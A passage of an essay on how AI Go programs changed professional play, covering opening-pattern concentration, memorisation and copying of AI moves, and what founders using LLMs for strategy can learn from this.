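The first three objections come from tuesdaybornwhale, and the fourth follows from the same reasoning. Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time rather than whole games, and early in the game the corners barely affect each other. In one of the critic's practice games, the position by move 7 was not in a database of 80,000 games, yet every move through move 36 was memorised for its corner.

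These objections are strong. The tests rule out professionals replaying entire AI games from memory, but they may still be replaying AI's corner patterns. Doing that well takes some judgement, because a player has to choose a pattern that suits the stones elsewhere on the board. tuesdaybornwhale estimates that a tournament game requires five to ten real decisions before move 60. The measured gain probably comes from both better memory and better choices, in unknown proportions.

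Memorising also saves time, a benefit that move quality doesn't measure. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *The dual edges of AI* that professionals now spend less time on standard corner patterns and more on later stages, where preparation is of little use. Likewise, a founder with a good template for supplier contracts can spend more time on decisions that no template covers.

### New patterns, and fewer of them

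*The dual edges of AI* is mainly about which corner patterns professionals use. The researchers defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and tracked the use of these patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021. A good pattern leaves both players with equal chances. Before AI, players could judge this only by experience, and some patterns used for generations turned out to favour one side.

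After 2017, professionals quickly abandoned the patterns they had favoured. The most popular new pattern went from almost no use to 18.7% of play. The new patterns were better balanced, but players concentrated on a few of them. The four most common patterns rose to 37% of play, after 15 years at 8% to 13%.

The researchers also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If s is each pattern's share of play, the index is the sum of the squared shares:

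index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If ten patterns have 10% each, the index is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one pattern has 55% and nine others have 5% each, the index is 0.325. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular patterns that would give the same index, which is 10 in the first case and about 3 in the second.

In professional Go, the concentration index, which sums the squared share of each pattern, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. This is equivalent to a fall from 200 equally used patterns to 20. The new favourite pattern may account for most of the rise. It makes up 18.7% of play and so contributes 0.187², or 0.035, which is 70% of the index if both figures peaked in the same year. The 63% of play outside the top four patterns may therefore still be varied.

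This loss of variety and the rise in novelty can both be true because the two studies measure different things. The novelty score compares a game with earlier games, while the concentration index compares games from the same year with each other. If every professional abandons an old pattern for the same new one, both measures go up.

Whole games can also stay unique when their parts are standard. With 20 patterns for each of four corners, players can make 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, even before counting the order in which they play the corners. This is more than twice the number of professional games in the 2003–2021 archive. With 200 patterns there would be 1.6 billion, but either number is large enough for most games to differ from all previous games early on. An AI-written plan could mislead a founder in the same way. She may never have seen its combination of customer, price and sales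 channel, even though every competitor's AI recommends each part.

The best players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that strong players can use the new patterns more because they understand them better. Strong players may also avoid inferior patterns because their opponents are prepared to punish them. Weaker players improved slightly more in move quality, which is compatible with either explanation because they had more mistakes to remove.

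### Copying moves that nobody can explain

Ten years after AlphaGo's victory, many players have mixed feelings about the change, Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2026 (excerpted in Fanatical Futurist, 2026). Ke Jie, a former world number one, complained in 2021 that seeing the same openings over and over was tiring and painful. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, said that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" isn't art. Even top players don't always understand AI's moves, according to excerpts from the article that another user posted on a chess forum where smatovic (2026) had linked to it.

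The article also reports that over a third of top players' moves replicate AI's recommendations. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* gives a figure of just over 37% for Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player. These figures are weak evidence of copying without a comparison to how often players made the programs' preferred moves before the programs existed. In the 2023 study, about 40% of opening moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those years came before AlphaGo. In many positions only one move is sensible, and a good player finds it without help. An increase in matching after 2017 is better evidence of AI's influence, and Choi and his co-authors found one. It was largest for the program's first choice, but either learning or copying would produce that pattern.

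According to the Go teacher Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, quoted in *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026), students at an online school used AI during practice games with no prize at stake. Most did it out of curiosity or laziness, glancing at a program already running on a second screen when they got stuck on an annoying move. tuesdaybornwhale describes an acquaintance who reached the top rank of a Go server and credited AI with teaching him, but his games showed that he was using it to choose his moves.

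These stories are about amateurs with a program open beside them, so they illustrate cognitive offloading better than they describe professionals, who have to play from memory. But they suggest why someone might sincerely overestimate how much they had learned. The acquaintance could understand each move when he saw it, and may have mistaken that for being able to find it himself.

Copying stronger players is much older than AI. Professionals used to learn from books and records of past games, and students memorised corner patterns long before they could explain them. Now everyone studies with AI programs that recommend nearly the same moves and can't explain them. Past masters disagreed with each other and could explain their moves, so a student who copied one of them at least heard reasons and knew that rivals played differently.

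AI has also made good teaching easier to get. Strong programs are free, whereas a promising player once needed to live near other strong players. Kim's article links this wider access to more women rising in the game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that Lee said in March 2026 that AI could lower the barriers to learning Go, though he was demonstrating a company's AI product at the time. In a lecture the previous December, reported by The Asia Business Daily, he said that teachers forbid certain moves that AI plays without hesitation, and that this had shown him how trapped people are by fixed ideas.

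Lee's two positions are compatible. AI corrected mistakes that human teachers had passed down for generations, and it also made professional games more alike. The corrections probably matter more than the lost variety to a player who wants to win, though a spectator may well prefer the older, more varied games.

### Seeing the answer or seeing the alternatives

Professionals hardly improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, when they could study its games but not query it. The improvement the 2021 study measured came after Leela Zero's release. Leela Zero showed, for any position a player entered, the moves it had considered, the chance of winning after each and the likely continuation. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from AI when they can see its reasoning, but not from its actions alone.

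Karlsson doubts this. Based on players' online discussions, he thinks most players use the programs to find the moves where their chance of winning suddenly dropped, and pay little attention to the reasoning. The reader who corrected his other claim replies that strong players do explore the variations in depth, and question the program wherever they are unsure.

Both could be right about different players, and their effects can't be separated by timing because Leela Zero introduced the reasoning and the grading together. It also let players analyze their own games instead of watching someone else's. In an interview quoted by Choi and his co-authors, Shin Jin-seo said that a move that lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 40% is an error, and one that lowers it from 80% to 20% is a critical mistake. Before AI, players had to argue about which move had lost the game.

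### Sparring with chess computers

People can also learn from a program that plays no better than they do. Fabian Gaessler and Helge Piezunka showed this in a 2023 study, summarised by Choi and colleagues, of about 20,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players could not until 1989, so the researchers could compare players with and without them.

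The computers helped players who were weaker than the machines and had few people to practise with, by serving as opponents. They were imperfect substitutes for humans because they didn't make the mistakes a human would, so players got no practice in exploiting those mistakes.

Before AlphaGo, Go had a similar program called Crazy Stone. It came out in 2015 with a rating just under 2,000, when the best humans were at about 3,800, and professionals' moves didn't improve after its release. Choi and his co-authors present this as a difference from chess. But professionals were far stronger than Crazy Stone, so the chess result would also lead us to expect no benefit for them. The results from both games fit the same pattern, in which a program helps players who are weaker than it is.

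Players can use modern Go programs both as practice opponents and as teachers. Lantz notes in *go lives* that many professionals play practice games against KataGo. For a founder, an LLM may be more realistic as a practice opponent than as a teacher. She can have it play a sceptical hospital buyer and practise answering its objections, even if it knows less about hospitals than a real buyer does. The chess study suggests that she would gain little if she already sells to hospitals for a living.

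### What carries over to business

In the 2021 draft of their paper, Choi and his co-authors described decisions in Go as similar to those of managers, since both rely on intuition under uncertainty and time pressure. In the final version, they warn that Go may differ from other fields. It differs greatly from a choice like the sensor founder's.

| | A move in Go | Choosing a market |
|---|---|---|
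| Options | The rules define them all | The founder has to think of them |
| Who can grade the choice | A program that beats every human | Nobody |
| Time until the grade | Seconds | A year or more |
| Graded decisions | About 108 per player in an average game | One or two per company |
| When rivals copy a good choice | It stays sound | It may stop being profitable |

The last row means that homogenisation is a bigger problem in business than in Go, where a balanced corner pattern stays balanced however many people play it.

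An LLM's advice on strategy also lacks what seems to have mattered most in a Go program's output, an estimate of how good each alternative is. A founder reading an LLM's plan for her company is in much the same position as a professional watching AlphaGo in 2016, who could see only the moves it played. She is worse off in one respect, because AlphaGo's moves were known to win games. Unlike a Go program, an LLM can explain its advice in words, but its reasons may be persuasive and wrong.

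In Go, weaker players gained at least as much from AI as stronger ones, and Choi and his co-authors suggest that a company with a limited budget might give AI training to its weaker performers first. In the Kenyan experiment, however, owners who started out weak did worse with an AI adviser. One possible reason is that the Go program attached a winning probability to each suggestion, so even a poor judge could tell which was best. Both kinds of AI typically offered three to five suggestions, but the Kenyan owners had to choose for themselves, and poor judges may have chosen badly. Giving AI advice to the weakest decision-makers first could therefore be a mistake where nobody can score the suggestions.

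Choi and his co-authors found the largest gains early in the game and attribute this to uncertainty, which is greatest when the board is nearly empty. If they are right, managers should learn most from AI where the future is least clear. But early positions in Go also recur from game to game, whereas late ones almost never do, and studying a position helps players only if something like it comes up again. Since early positions are both more uncertain and more likely to recur, the data can't separate the two explanations. In business, very uncertain decisions, such as a founder's choice of market, often don't recur. If repetition explains the gains, founders will learn more from AI about routine decisions, such as pricing a renewal or answering a tender, than about which market to choose.

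Founders could still use part of the professionals' method, which is to play first without help and then look for their worst mistake. They can do this with any decision that gets a clear result within weeks. For example, a founder might write down which of two sales emails she expects to get more replies, ask an LLM for its prediction, and send each to a random half of her list. After several such tests, she could study the ones where she was most wrong. Twenty tests a year would teach her something about her customers and about whether the LLM's predictions are better than hers. For slower decisions, the nearest equivalent is the forecast log that a fund might keep.

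The founder can also check whether she understands a strategy or has only copied it. Go players find this out when an opponent plays an unexpected move. She can ask a colleague to change one assumption in her AI-assisted plan, for example by raising the time hospitals take to approve a supplier from one year to two. She then has to explain, without the chatbot, which parts of the plan should change and which should stay. If she can't, she has memorised the plan without understanding it, but she still has time to work out the reasons behind it before a hospital does something she didn't plan for.
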